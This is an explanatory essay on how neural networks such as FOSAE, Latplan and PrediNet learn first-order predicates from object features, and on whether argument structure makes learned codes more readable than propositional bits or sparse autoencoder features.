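# Learning first-order predicates from object features, and what they add to the transparency of neural networks

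## Propositions, predicates and learned codes

Predicate learning is the part of machine learning that deals with functions from objects to truth values. For example, "is to the left of" takes two objects and returns true or false. In many systems, a person picks the relations beforehand and labels examples of each. An unsupervised system instead receives object features, a list of numbers for each object in a scene (such as its pixels and position), and learns relations that nobody chose. *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (Asai, 2019) introduced the best-known system of this kind, the First-Order State AutoEncoder (FOSAE), which selects objects from a scene and computes truth values for them.

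Part of the appeal of learning predicates is transparency. Most neural networks store what they have learned about a scene as numbers that mean nothing to a reader, whereas a statement such as "left-of(tile 1, tile 2) is true" at least names the things it is about. How much that helps is an open question and depends on some distinctions from logic.

### One scene, written twice

A two-by-two grid holds three numbered tiles. Tile 1 is at the top left, tile 2 at the top right and tile 3 at the bottom left. The bottom-right square is empty, so a neighbouring tile can slide into it.

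A proposition is a statement with no internal parts that is true or false of the whole scene. Its truth value is 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. "Tile 1 is at the top left" will do as a proposition so long as one treats the entire sentence as a single lump. Three tiles and four squares give twelve such statements. Going through the squares from top left to bottom right, for tile 1, then tile 2, then tile 3, the scene comes out as

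`1000 0100 0010`

Anyone who knows the order of the twelve bits can read this. Without the order, nothing about the sixth bit shows that it concerns tile 2, or a tile at all. The textbook section *15.1 Exploiting Relational Structure* gives an example from an electrical system, where the propositions up_s2 and up_s3 have no internal structure. A person can tell from the names that two switches are in the same position, but the spelling has no meaning in the logic, so p and q would work just as well.

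A predicate does have parts. It is a function that takes one or more objects, its arguments, and returns a truth value. Its arity is the number of objects it takes: one for a unary predicate such as in-top-row(a), two for a binary one such as left-of(a, b). The ordered group of objects that it receives on one occasion is an argument tuple. The order matters, since left-of(1, 2) is true here and left-of(2, 1) is false. Let left-of(a, b) hold whenever a's column is further left than b's, whatever the rows, and let above(a, b) hold whenever a's row is higher. The scene is then

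`left-of(1, 2)   left-of(3, 2)   above(1, 3)   above(2, 3)`

with everything else false. Three tiles make six ordered pairs, so two binary predicates yield twelve truth values, and those twelve pin down the arrangement exactly. The bits took twelve as well, so the second description is no shorter. What differs is that twelve unrelated statements lie behind the bits, while two functions, each used six times, lie behind the predicates. Put a tile 4 in the empty square and left-of(3, 4) already has a value. The bit string has no place for tile 4 until somebody adds one.

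The extension of a predicate is the set of argument tuples for which it is true. In this scene the extension of left-of is {(1, 2), (3, 2)}. The predicate "b is tile 2" has the same extension here, although it has nothing to do with position. If tile 2 slides down, the two extensions still match. If tile 1 then slides right into the square that tile 2 left, left-of holds of (3, 1) and (3, 2), while "b is tile 2" still holds of (1, 2) and (3, 2). Several predicates can fit the same true cases, so a few examples may not be enough to identify an unnamed predicate.

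In planning research, propositions are built from predicates. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) defines a predicate as a name plus a list of parameters, a binding as a choice of a different object for each parameter, and a proposition as a predicate together with a binding. By this definition, left-of(1, 2) is also a proposition, a "ground instance" of left-of. This usage is harmless if one keeps track of whether a program has access to the predicate and its objects or only to the proposition's truth value. Renaming left-of(1, 2) to p7 is enough to remove the predicate and objects while keeping the truth value. Recovering them is difficult because p7 contains no information about which objects it referred to.

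### Atomic, factored and structured representations

Asai takes his terms from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which ranks descriptions of the world by expressive power. The least expressive, an atomic representation, gives each state only a name. The three tiles can be arranged in 24 ways, so we could number the arrangements 1 to 24 and call the current one state 17. We could then tell only whether two states are the same, which is enough for some tasks, such as finding a route through a list of cities.

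A factored representation splits the state into a fixed set of variables, each with a value. The twelve bits are one example, and three variables that each give the square of one tile are another. Two different states can have some of these values in common. Sliding tile 2 down changes only two of the twelve bits, so a program can work out the new state from the old one without a complete table of states.

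A structured representation contains objects, with attributes and relations between them. Russell and Norvig's illustration is a truck reversing into a farm's drive while a loose cow blocks its path. No designer would have reserved a variable for that situation, but a language with terms for trucks, cows and blocking can describe it. Such a language can also be far more concise. The rules of chess take a page or two in first-order logic, the logic of objects and predicates, and thousands of pages in propositional logic. However, reasoning and learning get harder as a language becomes more expressive.

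### From an image to bits

A person wrote both descriptions of the tiles, but an autoencoder is a neural network that learns a description without human help. Its first half, the encoder f, turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of numbers z = f(x), called the latent code. Its second half, the decoder g, turns the code back into an image x̂ = g(z). Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the distance between x and x̂, usually the sum of squared pixel differences. Training needs no labels because the target output is the input itself. The latent code is typically smaller than the image, so the network cannot just copy the pixels.

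*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2018) applies this idea in Latplan, a system that plans from images. A classical planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. Classical planners work with true-or-false statements, which a person normally has to write. Latplan receives only pairs of images, showing the states before and after a legal move, without a label identifying the move.

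The component that supplies the statements is the State AutoEncoder. Its latent code is a propositional code, made of bits that each describe the whole image and take no arguments. Getting bits out of a neural network takes some care. Rounding an ordinary latent code after training fails, because the decoder has never trained on inputs near 0 and 1. Rounding during training fails too, because the operation has no useful derivative and the standard training method depends on derivatives. Asai and Fukunaga used an activation function called Gumbel-Softmax instead. In its two-valued form, the encoder computes a number l for each bit and the bit's value is

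z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ)

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the noise is random, and the "temperature" τ falls towards zero as training proceeds. Leave out the noise and take l = 0.5. At τ = 1 the value is about 0.62, and at τ = 0.1 about 0.99. The code hardens gradually, and the decoder learns along the way to work from near-binary values.

A code needs at least log₂ 24 bits, rounded up to five, to distinguish 24 arrangements. The hand-made code used twelve, which suggests that a learned bit need bear little resemblance to "tile 1 is at the top left". Designers usually allow more bits than the minimum, but in a five-bit code the scene might be 01101, with each bit true in some mixed half of the arrangements. Hashing the pixels would be an easier way to get a code, but Asai and Fukunaga wanted two slightly different pictures of the same state to share a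 code. They also wanted the code to cover unseen states and to be convertible back into an image.

Once the images are bit strings, moves are easy to write down. In the hand-made code, sliding tile 2 down changes `1000 0100 0010` to `1000 0001 0010`. The first string gives the move's preconditions, and the effects are the bits that change, with bit 6 turning off and bit 8 turning on. The simpler of Asai and Fukunaga's two methods listed every possible move in a puzzle this way and passed the list to Fast Downward, an off-the-shelf planner. On the 8-puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles on a three-by-three grid, it found a shortest solution of 31 moves to one of the hardest positions. This method needs every move in advance, so their other method learned moves from a sample. Given clean images, it solved 72% to 100% of 8-puzzle problems that lay seven random steps from the goal, depending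 on the pictures on the tiles, but only 6% to 29% at fourteen steps. They attributed the failures to a three-minute time limit. The bits therefore hold enough information about the scene for planning, at least in small puzzles where every image shows the complete state.

### Why the plan had to come back as pictures

The learned propositions are much less useful to a person than to a planner. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal paper under the same main title, includes part of a file that Latplan generated for the 15-puzzle. The file contains 200 propositions, z0 to z199. One action requires, among other things, that z36 be true and z16 false, and it makes z60 true and z87 false. A plan is a path through states described by these propositions.

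Asai and Fukunaga expected that the meaning of each state might be obscure to a human observer, so Latplan's last step runs every intermediate bit string through the decoder and shows the plan as a row of images. Asai and colleagues attribute this obscurity to unsupervised training, during which the network determines what each bit stands for, and that need not match any human concept. The reconstruction loss measures only how well the decoder reproduces the image, so swapping two bits throughout the code and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the loss unchanged.

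Some bits have no stable meaning, even within the network. When the encoder gives a bit a probability of being true near one half, noise determines its value, and Asai and colleagues found that such bits may flip between identical or nearly identical images. They devised countermeasures, mainly to help the planner, but a reader also cannot interpret a flipping bit, because it represents no consistent condition.

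The decoded pictures make the plan easy to follow but do not explain the code. A viewer can watch the tiles slide into place and see that the plan works, yet still be unable to say what z36 stands for or predict its value on a new image. Xi and colleagues describe Latplan's models as propositional and uninterpretable, and add that the code cannot generalise to problems with different objects. Asai and colleagues concede this limit on objects, which means that a new object requires retraining.

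### Symbol grounding

The underlying issue is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary goes from symbols to more symbols and never reaches what they are about. Harnad asked how a system could have meanings of its own, not ones "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he posed the problem only for symbolic AI and hoped to solve it by combining symbols with neural networks. Latplan combines the two, but Asai and colleagues use a more modest definition, in which a symbol is a name with a referent and grounding is the assignment of referents to names. The referent of a predicate symbol is a function that returns true or false, whether a person programmed it or a network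 learned it. They also want the system to generate its own symbols, because symbols that people supply bring human categories with them. By this definition z36 is grounded, since the encoder computes a value for it from any image, though this may not be meaning in Harnad's sense. The problem for transparency is that a symbol can have a definite referent that nobody can put into words, and a system that generates its own symbols doesn't supply descriptions of them.

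### Three questions to keep apart

FOSAE moves from a factored latent code to a structured, first-order one, made of predicates applied to identified objects. The predicates have machine-generated labels rather than names chosen by people. It is easy to confuse three questions about such systems that require different evidence.

Here, a network counts as having learned predicates if it selects some objects and returns truth values for them that are enough to reconstruct the scene. Reconstruction loss and success in planning are both direct evidence of whether it has done so.

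A learned predicate that takes two arguments may still not express a relation between them. Asai raises this worry about earlier networks that took in several objects at once. Later layers might give some arguments zero weight, so that a two-place function would report an attribute of only one object. For example, "b is tile 2" takes the pair (a, b) and has the same extension as left-of in the opening scene, but changing a never changes its value. Low reconstruction loss does not rule out such a predicate. Detecting it requires varying each argument separately and observing the output, or testing whether networks with binary predicates can do something that networks with unary predicates cannot.

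A predicate is readable if someone who has studied it can state its condition and predict its value on new cases, so the evidence for readability has to come from people. Being a relation does not make a predicate readable. A predicate that holds when a's number plus the number of b's column is odd is a relation, since it depends on both arguments, but few people would guess its condition from a page of examples. Most people would work out "b is tile 2" within a minute, though it depends only on b and so is not a relation.

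## Why argument structure might make a code readable

FOSAE's predicates have no human names, but Asai argues briefly that people might understand them anyway. Suppose a network produces a predicate and labels it pred, and that pred(0, 1) and pred(1, 2) are both true. A person can guess that pred means "plus one". If pred(monkey, banana) is true, a sensible guess is eating or holding. Asai calls such guessing "impossible" with a propositional code, where a reader knows only each variable's index and whether it is true.

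By definition, a first-order code shows which objects each statement concerns. Asai also needs the reader to recognise the objects, and the pattern the reader spots in a few true cases to be the condition the network computes, but neither is guaranteed.

Both examples are readable in large part because the reader recognises the objects. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 have a familiar order, and most people know what monkeys do with bananas. If the statements were pred(o4, o9) and pred(o9, o2), the reader could still see that o9 occurs in both, but would no longer think of "plus one". With images, showing the objects themselves solves this problem, and Asai does so by drawing each selected object in its place.

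### Counting the candidates

Finding the right pattern is harder, because two true cases settle very little. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairs of an object with itself. A binary relation on them is a choice of true or false for each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. Knowing that (0, 1) and (1, 2) are true fixes two of the nine choices and leaves seven open, so 2⁷ = 128 relations still fit. "Plus one" is among them, but so are "less than" and "differs by one":

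| Relation | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is a plus one | true | true | false | false | false |
| a is less than b | true | true | true | false | false |
| a and b differ by one | true | true | false | true | false |

If pred is "plus one", no further true case exists, and only false cases can rule out the other two. Learning that (0, 2) is false rules out "less than", and learning that (1, 0) is false rules out "differs by one". Learning that (2, 2) is false also halves the number of candidates, but it rules out none of the three that a person would think of. The useful false cases are near misses, which are so similar to true cases that a plausible wrong guess would count them as true. In the argument, Asai mentions only true cases, although the figure showing FOSAE's predicates puts false argument pairs beside the true ones.

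Even all nine values don't determine how the relation applies to a new object. On 0, 1 and 2, "a is less than b and their sum is odd" holds of exactly the same pairs as "plus one". If the number 3 is added, the two relations differ at (0, 3), where only the first holds. A fourth object adds seven new pairs, so 2^7 = 128 relations on four objects agree with the nine known values.

N objects form N^A tuples of arity A, so there are 2^(N^A) possible relations of that arity. For the nine objects of the 8-puzzle (eight tiles and the blank), that gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ binary relations. Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020) had even more possible relations to choose from when they designed tasks about objects on a three-by-three grid for *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*. Each square holds one of n kinds of object or nothing, so there are (n + 1)⁹ possible images, and a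 relation can be true of any set of them. They call the number of relations "astronomical" and add that only a few make intuitive sense.

People still answer "plus one" at once because they don't give 128 relations equal weight, but try short, familiar descriptions first. This works well unless the network has learned a relation that lacks such a description, in which case it misleads them. Shanahan and colleagues could prevent this in their tasks by picking a handful of intuitive relations themselves, but in unsupervised training nobody picks the relations.

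### Reading a bit from the scenes that switch it on

Asai is right about a reader who has only the bits. But a reader who has only pred(o4, o9), with no picture of either object, would understand little more. In a fair comparison, both readers would see the scenes.

In the hand-made code for the three tiles, bit 6 is on in 6 of the 24 arrangements. Someone who compares pictures of those six will see that tile 2 is always at the top right, while tiles 1 and 3 move about, and can then predict the bit for any arrangement. So bit 6 is readable even though it has no arguments. If a learned bit were on in some mixed half of the arrangements, the same person would see twelve pictures with nothing obvious in common. That bit would be hard to read because of the condition that turns it on, not because it lacks arguments.

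Researchers who study language models read units this way in bulk. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long vector of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an autoencoder for such vectors, with z as its latent code:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the W's and b's, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike the code in an ordinary autoencoder, z is much longer than the input, but training penalises the SAE for using many entries at once. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an SAE that turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384, and typically fewer than 1% of the entries in such a code are active on a given input. Researchers call each entry of z a feature, but these features are different from the object features that FOSAE receives. An SAE feature has an index and a value at each token but no name or list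 of arguments, so researchers work out its meaning from the text that activates it.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for this job. They recorded where each SAE feature was active in a sample of 10 million tokens. For each feature, they gave Llama forty passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at $200 for a million features.

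To check a label, they gave it to a language model along with other passages. In detection, the model predicts from the label which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. The median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 on both for random labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports almost the same medians, 0.75 and 0.76, for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another common check, simulation, in which a model predicts from the label where the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation.

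With a typical label, the language model therefore classifies about three passages in four correctly, halfway between chance and a perfect score. Because a model does the classifying, the scores are only indirect evidence about human readers. But Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

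Reading of this kind may be possible, but comparing SAE features with Latplan's bits is a little too favourable to the bits. An SAE applies the same encoder to every token, so an SAE feature resembles a unary predicate whose argument is a token in its context. The marks in the prompt show the labelling model which token to look at, whereas a bit that covers a whole image has no such mark. However, an SAE feature doesn't record which other words matter. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it fitted the active words, such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection because it was too vague about which sentences those words had to be in.

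### How labels from examples go wrong

Given the number of relations, we would expect several descriptions to fit the same examples, and this happens with SAE labels. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the feature's whole range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and a label that covered them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. With another feature, the wider sample hid the pattern. The strongest passages led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

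False cases also cause trouble. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage without the feature is usually about something unrelated, and an imprecise label rules it out as easily as a precise one. This is like learning that pred(2, 2) is false. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a check in the opposite direction, generating new text from the label and seeing whether the feature responds.

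A label can also be accurate without identifying its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Some repetition is expected, since the features came from many layers of two models and the labels averaged three words. But the experts' notes also record differences between features that share a label. For example, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra and another in scientific writing. Telling 722 features apart takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplies about 6.65 on average, which leaves the reader choosing among roughly seven features.

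Other SAE features may have no condition worth stating. Kim and colleagues had three experts sort 16,384 features. Each expert reached a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 of them, and a classifier extended the verdicts, much less accurately, to the rest. By this rough count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. The experts attributed most of the failures to features that were active on examples with no coherent pattern. They also found by hand a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right by itself, and an expert noticed the exception only when reading the two features side by side.

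Judgements about single features are also unreliable because they can change with the examples drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the labelling and scoring with different random draws of examples from the same body of text. Average scores were mostly stable, but on three of the four tests, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A median such as 0.74 is therefore more reliable than any one feature's score.

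Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection in *SAEVerbalizer* that labels inferred from examples describe what the examples share and may miss what the feature represents inside the model. They trained a language model to write a label directly from the feature's column in W_dec, without seeing any examples. But they trained it on labels that other models had inferred from examples, and they graded its output by agreement with such labels (56% on one test set of 1,000 features). Their results therefore can't show that the new labels are more accurate.

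### What a list of arguments adds

The main benefit of arguments is that they identify the objects a reader needs to look at. Left-of(1, 2) concerns only tiles 1 and 2. A propositional bit with the same truth value would be on in 8 of the 24 arrangements, and the reader would have to compare those eight pictures to discover that tile 3 is irrelevant. In the 8-puzzle, there would be six irrelevant tiles and many more pictures to compare. Shanahan and colleagues make a related complaint that, in networks without explicit structure, any objects and relations the network represents are "smeared across" a single vector, which makes them hard to interpret.

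Arguments also let a person interpret a predicate once and apply that interpretation to many tuples of objects. In the 8-puzzle, left-of applies to 56 ordered pairs of tiles. A propositional code that recorded each pair separately would need 56 bits, and a person would have to interpret each bit from its own set of pictures, without knowing beforehand that the bits were alike. The version of FOSAE that Asai chose for inspection produces 1,250 truth values for each scene from only 50 predicates. A person can also test a guess about one predicate several times on a single scene. Two statements that use the same predicate symbol involve the same function. When researchers give the same label to many SAE features, as with 101 units in McCann's data, the shared label is their own judgement and does not make the units equivalent.

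The function still has no name, so a person has to propose one, and two people may disagree, as "eating or holding" suggests. Asai accepts anonymous symbols for the sake of autonomy, arguing that a machine that lost contact with its operators in an underground cave would have to make up its own symbols.

Arguments do not keep the condition simple either. In the three-tile puzzle, the first argument can be any of three tiles in any of four squares, and the second can be either remaining tile in any of the three remaining squares, which makes 72 possibilities. A binary predicate can be true or false for each, so there are 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, such predicates. A bit that covers the whole scene classifies only 24 arrangements, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, such bits. Adding arguments here increases the number of possible conditions, and most of them have no short description in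 either code.

Designers can narrow the range of relations a network can learn by restricting their form. Shanahan and colleagues did this in PrediNet, which learns from labelled tasks. PrediNet represents two objects as vectors e₁ and e₂ and computes each relation as a difference, e₁·w − e₂·w, where w is a list of learned weights. If w picks out horizontal position, the result is the difference between the objects' horizontal positions. But training could equally produce weights that mix position with colour and shape, in which case the relation has no everyday description, even though its formula is simple.

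## How a network selects arguments and returns truth values

FOSAE is an autoencoder like Latplan's. Latplan's encoder computes every bit from the whole image, while FOSAE starts from a list of objects, picks a few at a time and passes each group to networks that return true or false. Asai assumes that a separate program, such as an object detector, finds the objects and supplies a feature vector for each one.

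### From object vectors to bits

FOSAE receives a scene with N objects as N vectors, x₁ to x_N, each with F features. The features depend on the task. For the 8-puzzle, Asai wrote fifteen features by hand for each of the nine objects. Nine encode the tile's number, three its column and three its row, each group as a one-hot vector (one entry is 1 and the rest are 0). For computer-generated pictures of blocks, each object has 3,072 pixel values and 200 numbers that record where its bounding box lies.

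The network contains U predicate units, and each unit has A attention networks, one for each argument place. An attention network takes the whole scene and returns N weights that add up to 1. The unit multiplies each object's vector by its weight and adds the results. For argument a of unit u:

g_ua = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where (w₁, …, w_N) = att_ua(x)

With three objects and the weights (0, 1, 0), this sum is simply x₂, so the attention network has selected object 2. The A selections together form the unit's argument tuple. Each of P predicate networks then takes the tuple and returns one bit:

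pred_p(g_u1, …, g_uA) = 0 or 1

Each unit has its own attention networks, but all units share the same P predicate networks, so pred₁ is the same function wherever it appears.

The units produce U × P bits in total, and the decoder must reconstruct all N × F features from those bits alone. Training adjusts the attention networks, the predicate networks and the decoder together to reduce the squared difference between the original and reconstructed features. The designer sets U, A and P before training, and Asai advises raising them until the error is low enough.

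### One pass by hand

The scene with three tiles is small enough to work through. To keep the arithmetic short, let each tile have three features (its number, its column and its row), counting columns and rows from 0 at the top left:

x₁ = (1, 0, 0)   x₂ = (2, 1, 0)   x₃ = (3, 0, 1)

This example has two units, two arguments and two predicates. It assumes that training has made pred₁ behave like left-of, testing whether a's column is smaller than b's, and pred₂ like above, testing whether a's row is smaller than b's. FOSAE does not guarantee that training will produce such predicates, but they make the steps easy to follow.

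| Unit | Attention weights | Arguments | pred₁ | pred₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | tile 1, tile 2 | 0 < 1, true | 0 < 0, false |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | tile 2, tile 3 | 1 < 0, false | 0 < 1, true |

The latent code is therefore `10 01`, and the decoder can't reliably turn these four bits into the nine numbers it has to output. If the units select the same tiles in every scene, two other arrangements also produce `10 01`. In one, only tile 3 has moved, to the bottom right. In the other, tile 1 is at the bottom left, tile 2 at the top right and tile 3 at the bottom right. The decoder gets the same input in all three cases, and the output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the three arrangements. If they are equally common, that puts tile 3 two-thirds of the way from the left column to the right one.

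A third unit that selected tile 3 and then tile 2 would distinguish the original scene from the other two, because left-of(3, 2) is true only in the original. The reconstruction loss shapes the selections by rewarding such distinctions. A unit that repeats another unit's selection adds no information, and neither does a predicate that always agrees with another, so varying both can reduce the loss.

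The decoder receives no direct information about which tiles a unit selected. In the example, it can use the first two bits as descriptions of tiles 1 and 2 only because unit 1 always selects those tiles.

### Making the selection definite

Ordinary attention networks return fractional weights, so the weighted sum mixes several objects. For example, if the weights for the three tiles are (0, 0.5, 0.5), the selected "object" is (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), a tile numbered 2.5 in the middle of the grid. With tile 1 as the first argument, left-of returns true, because 0 is less than 0.5. But tile 1 is to the left of tile 2 and not to the left of tile 3, so a reader cannot tell which fact the bit represents. Asai illustrates this with a has-a relation in which Bob has something that is half dog and half cat.

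Argmax would fix this by giving the object with the largest weight a 1 and the others a 0. But it has no useful derivative, so it blocks training, just as rounding does in Latplan.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the argmax with a smooth approximation. The two-valued version used in Latplan is a special case of it. In general there are k options with probabilities π₁ to π_k, and the output for option i is

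z_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. Each g_i is random noise, obtained by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u).

Without the noise, the formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, the probabilities (0.2, 0.8) stay the same at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares them to get 0.04 and 0.64, then rescales these to about (0.06, 0.94). At τ = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power. Since 0.8 is four times 0.2, the second result is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times the first, and the output is almost exactly (0, 1). Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal, and at τ = 10 the output is about (0.47, 0.53).

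The noise determines which option wins. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), who describe the same device in *The Concrete Distribution*, prove that option i has the largest output with probability π_i at any temperature. With probabilities (0.2, 0.8), the second option wins 80% of the time at both τ = 1 and τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature only widens the winner's lead, so during training an attention network that favours one object still occasionally selects another.

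Jang and colleagues explain that at a very low temperature the outputs are nearly one-hot, but the derivatives vary greatly from one sample to the next. Raising the temperature steadies the derivatives but turns the outputs into blends. They therefore start training at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero, then switch to exact one-hot outputs for evaluation. In one set of experiments they stopped at 0.5, where blends are still common.

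They also describe a "straight-through" version, which uses the exact one-hot vector to compute the output and the smooth one to compute derivatives. This version is still in use. For example, *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a model trained with it while the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5.

FOSAE uses Gumbel-Softmax both in its attention networks, which select among the N objects, and in its predicate networks, which select between true and false. Each bit therefore ends up as a definite value computed from specific objects, which makes it easier to interpret.

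Low temperature does not break a tie, though. Without noise, (0.5, 0.5) stays at (0.5, 0.5) at any temperature, because both numbers shrink equally. With noise, each option is selected half the time. So when an attention network gives tiles 2 and 3 equal weight, FOSAE selects tile 2 on some runs and tile 3 on others, even though each run is readable.

### Listing every tuple or selecting a few

Selecting arguments reduces the number of truth values a network has to compute. A network could instead apply every predicate to every possible tuple of objects. It would need no attention, and the code would contain every truth value a reader might ask about, but there are N^A tuples. Nine objects make 81 ordered pairs and 729 ordered triples, counting those that repeat an object. With 50 predicates, the network would compute 4,050 truth values for pairs or 36,450 for triples. The FOSAE that Asai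 chose for inspection has 25 units, so it computes 1,250 truth values for pairs. Switching to triples would add one attention network to each unit but leave that number unchanged.

The saving disappears when there are few objects. Three blocks make only nine ordered pairs, and Asai used ten units for the pictures of blocks. Listing all the pairs would have taken slightly less computation, and readers would not have had to work out which pair each unit had selected.

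The code also omits any pair of objects that no unit selects. In the hand-worked pass, no unit selected tiles 3 and 1, so the code has no bit for left-of(3, 1). A person can still feed those two vectors to the predicate network and read its answer. But if the units rarely select such pairs during training, the network gets little training on them, and its answer may follow no sensible pattern.

Some systems need the complete list. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes a system that learns rules with variables from images. For each way of assigning objects to a rule's variables, the system records the truth value of every condition that the rule might include, and learns from these values which conditions matter. A condition with no recorded value could not become part of a rule. By contrast, a few well-chosen tuples can be enough to reconstruct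 a scene, because many relations follow from others. For example, if tile 1 is left of tile 2, then tile 2 is not left of tile 1, so the second fact doesn't need a separate bit.

### Differences instead of truth values

PrediNet, which Shanahan and colleagues designed for labelled tasks, also selects pairs of objects, but its attention is soft and its relations are numbers. A convolutional network divides the image into n patches, describes each with a feature vector, and appends the patch's x and y coordinates. These vectors are the rows of a matrix L. PrediNet has to learn which patches to treat as objects, because it does not start from a list of objects.

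It does the selecting with k heads, which correspond to FOSAE's units. Each head selects two things, and for the first of them it computes

Q₁ = flatten(L) W_Q1   K = L W_K   E₁ = softmax(Q₁Kᵀ) L

The query Q₁ is a list of numbers computed from the whole image, and K holds a similar list, called a key, for each patch. A patch receives more weight the better its key matches the query. E₁ is the weighted sum of the patches, as g_ua is a weighted sum of objects in FOSAE. The head computes E₂ in the same way from a second query.

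Nothing drives the softmax towards one-hot weights, so E₁ can be a blend. Shanahan and colleagues plotted the weights and found that most of the attention fell on the centres of single objects. Some heads attended to halves or corners, and others spread their attention widely. They point out that a head can treat the background, or two identical objects, as one entity. FOSAE's hard attention rules out such blends, but it relies on another program to separate the objects correctly beforehand.

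Next, each head takes the difference E₁·w − E₂·w along each of j learned axes, which all heads share. If one axis represented the column, tiles 1 and 2 would give 0 − 1 = −1, and tiles 1 and 3 would give 0. Tile 1 and an equal blend of tiles 2 and 3 would give −0.5. Swapping the two selections changes only the sign. The head then appends the two coordinates of each selection to its j differences. In the main experiments, PrediNet had 32 heads and 16 relations, so its output was 32 × (16 + 4) = 640 numbers.

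Shanahan and colleagues read each of these numbers as a statement with three arguments, "the distance between a and b along axis i is d", rather than as a truth value. PrediNet computes d from a and b, so the statement is true for any scene. The information is therefore in the value of d, whereas in FOSAE it is in whether a statement holds.

To use PrediNet's output as ordinary predicates, somebody has to decide how large or small d must be. Shanahan and colleagues show this with a small example, converting the output of an eight-head network into a program in Prolog, a language for logical inference. The heads' attention patterns differed slightly even when they fell on the same region, so the researchers first had to cluster them into six named objects. They then asked which relations had a small value of d between one of these objects and any other. The program returned four answers, but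 Shanahan and colleagues say that without further analysis they have no intuitive understanding of the relations.

### Predicates with a fixed form

A designer can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance what form a predicate may take. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, do this for networks that learn logical rules for classification. For a feature x, the network learns a threshold t and computes

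p = tanh((x − t) / T)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and T is a temperature that falls during training. If x = 0.7 and t = 0.5, then p is about 0.20 at T = 1 and about 0.96 at T = 0.1. The predicate means "x is greater than t" whatever the training data, so a person can identify the condition without examples and predict the result for a new case by comparing x with t.

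Earlier models of this type used ordinary neural networks to turn raw features into predicates, and Baugh and colleagues note that such predicates are not inherently interpretable. In 2025 they used thresholds on two of their datasets but still used an ordinary network on a third.

Threshold predicates are readable only if the features are. "Age is greater than 50" is clear, but "entry 412 of the latent vector is greater than 0.3" is no easier to interpret than one of Latplan's bits. Each predicate also tests a single feature, so none of them expresses a relation between objects.

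However, a threshold can be applied to a difference between objects. In the three-tile scene, b's column minus a's column is greater than 0.5 exactly when a is to the left of b. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a similar approach for demonstrations of physical tasks. For example, the system groups similar relative positions of a cup and a tray into clusters, and each cluster becomes a candidate predicate. Such a predicate takes two arguments and returns a truth value, and a person can look up its condition.

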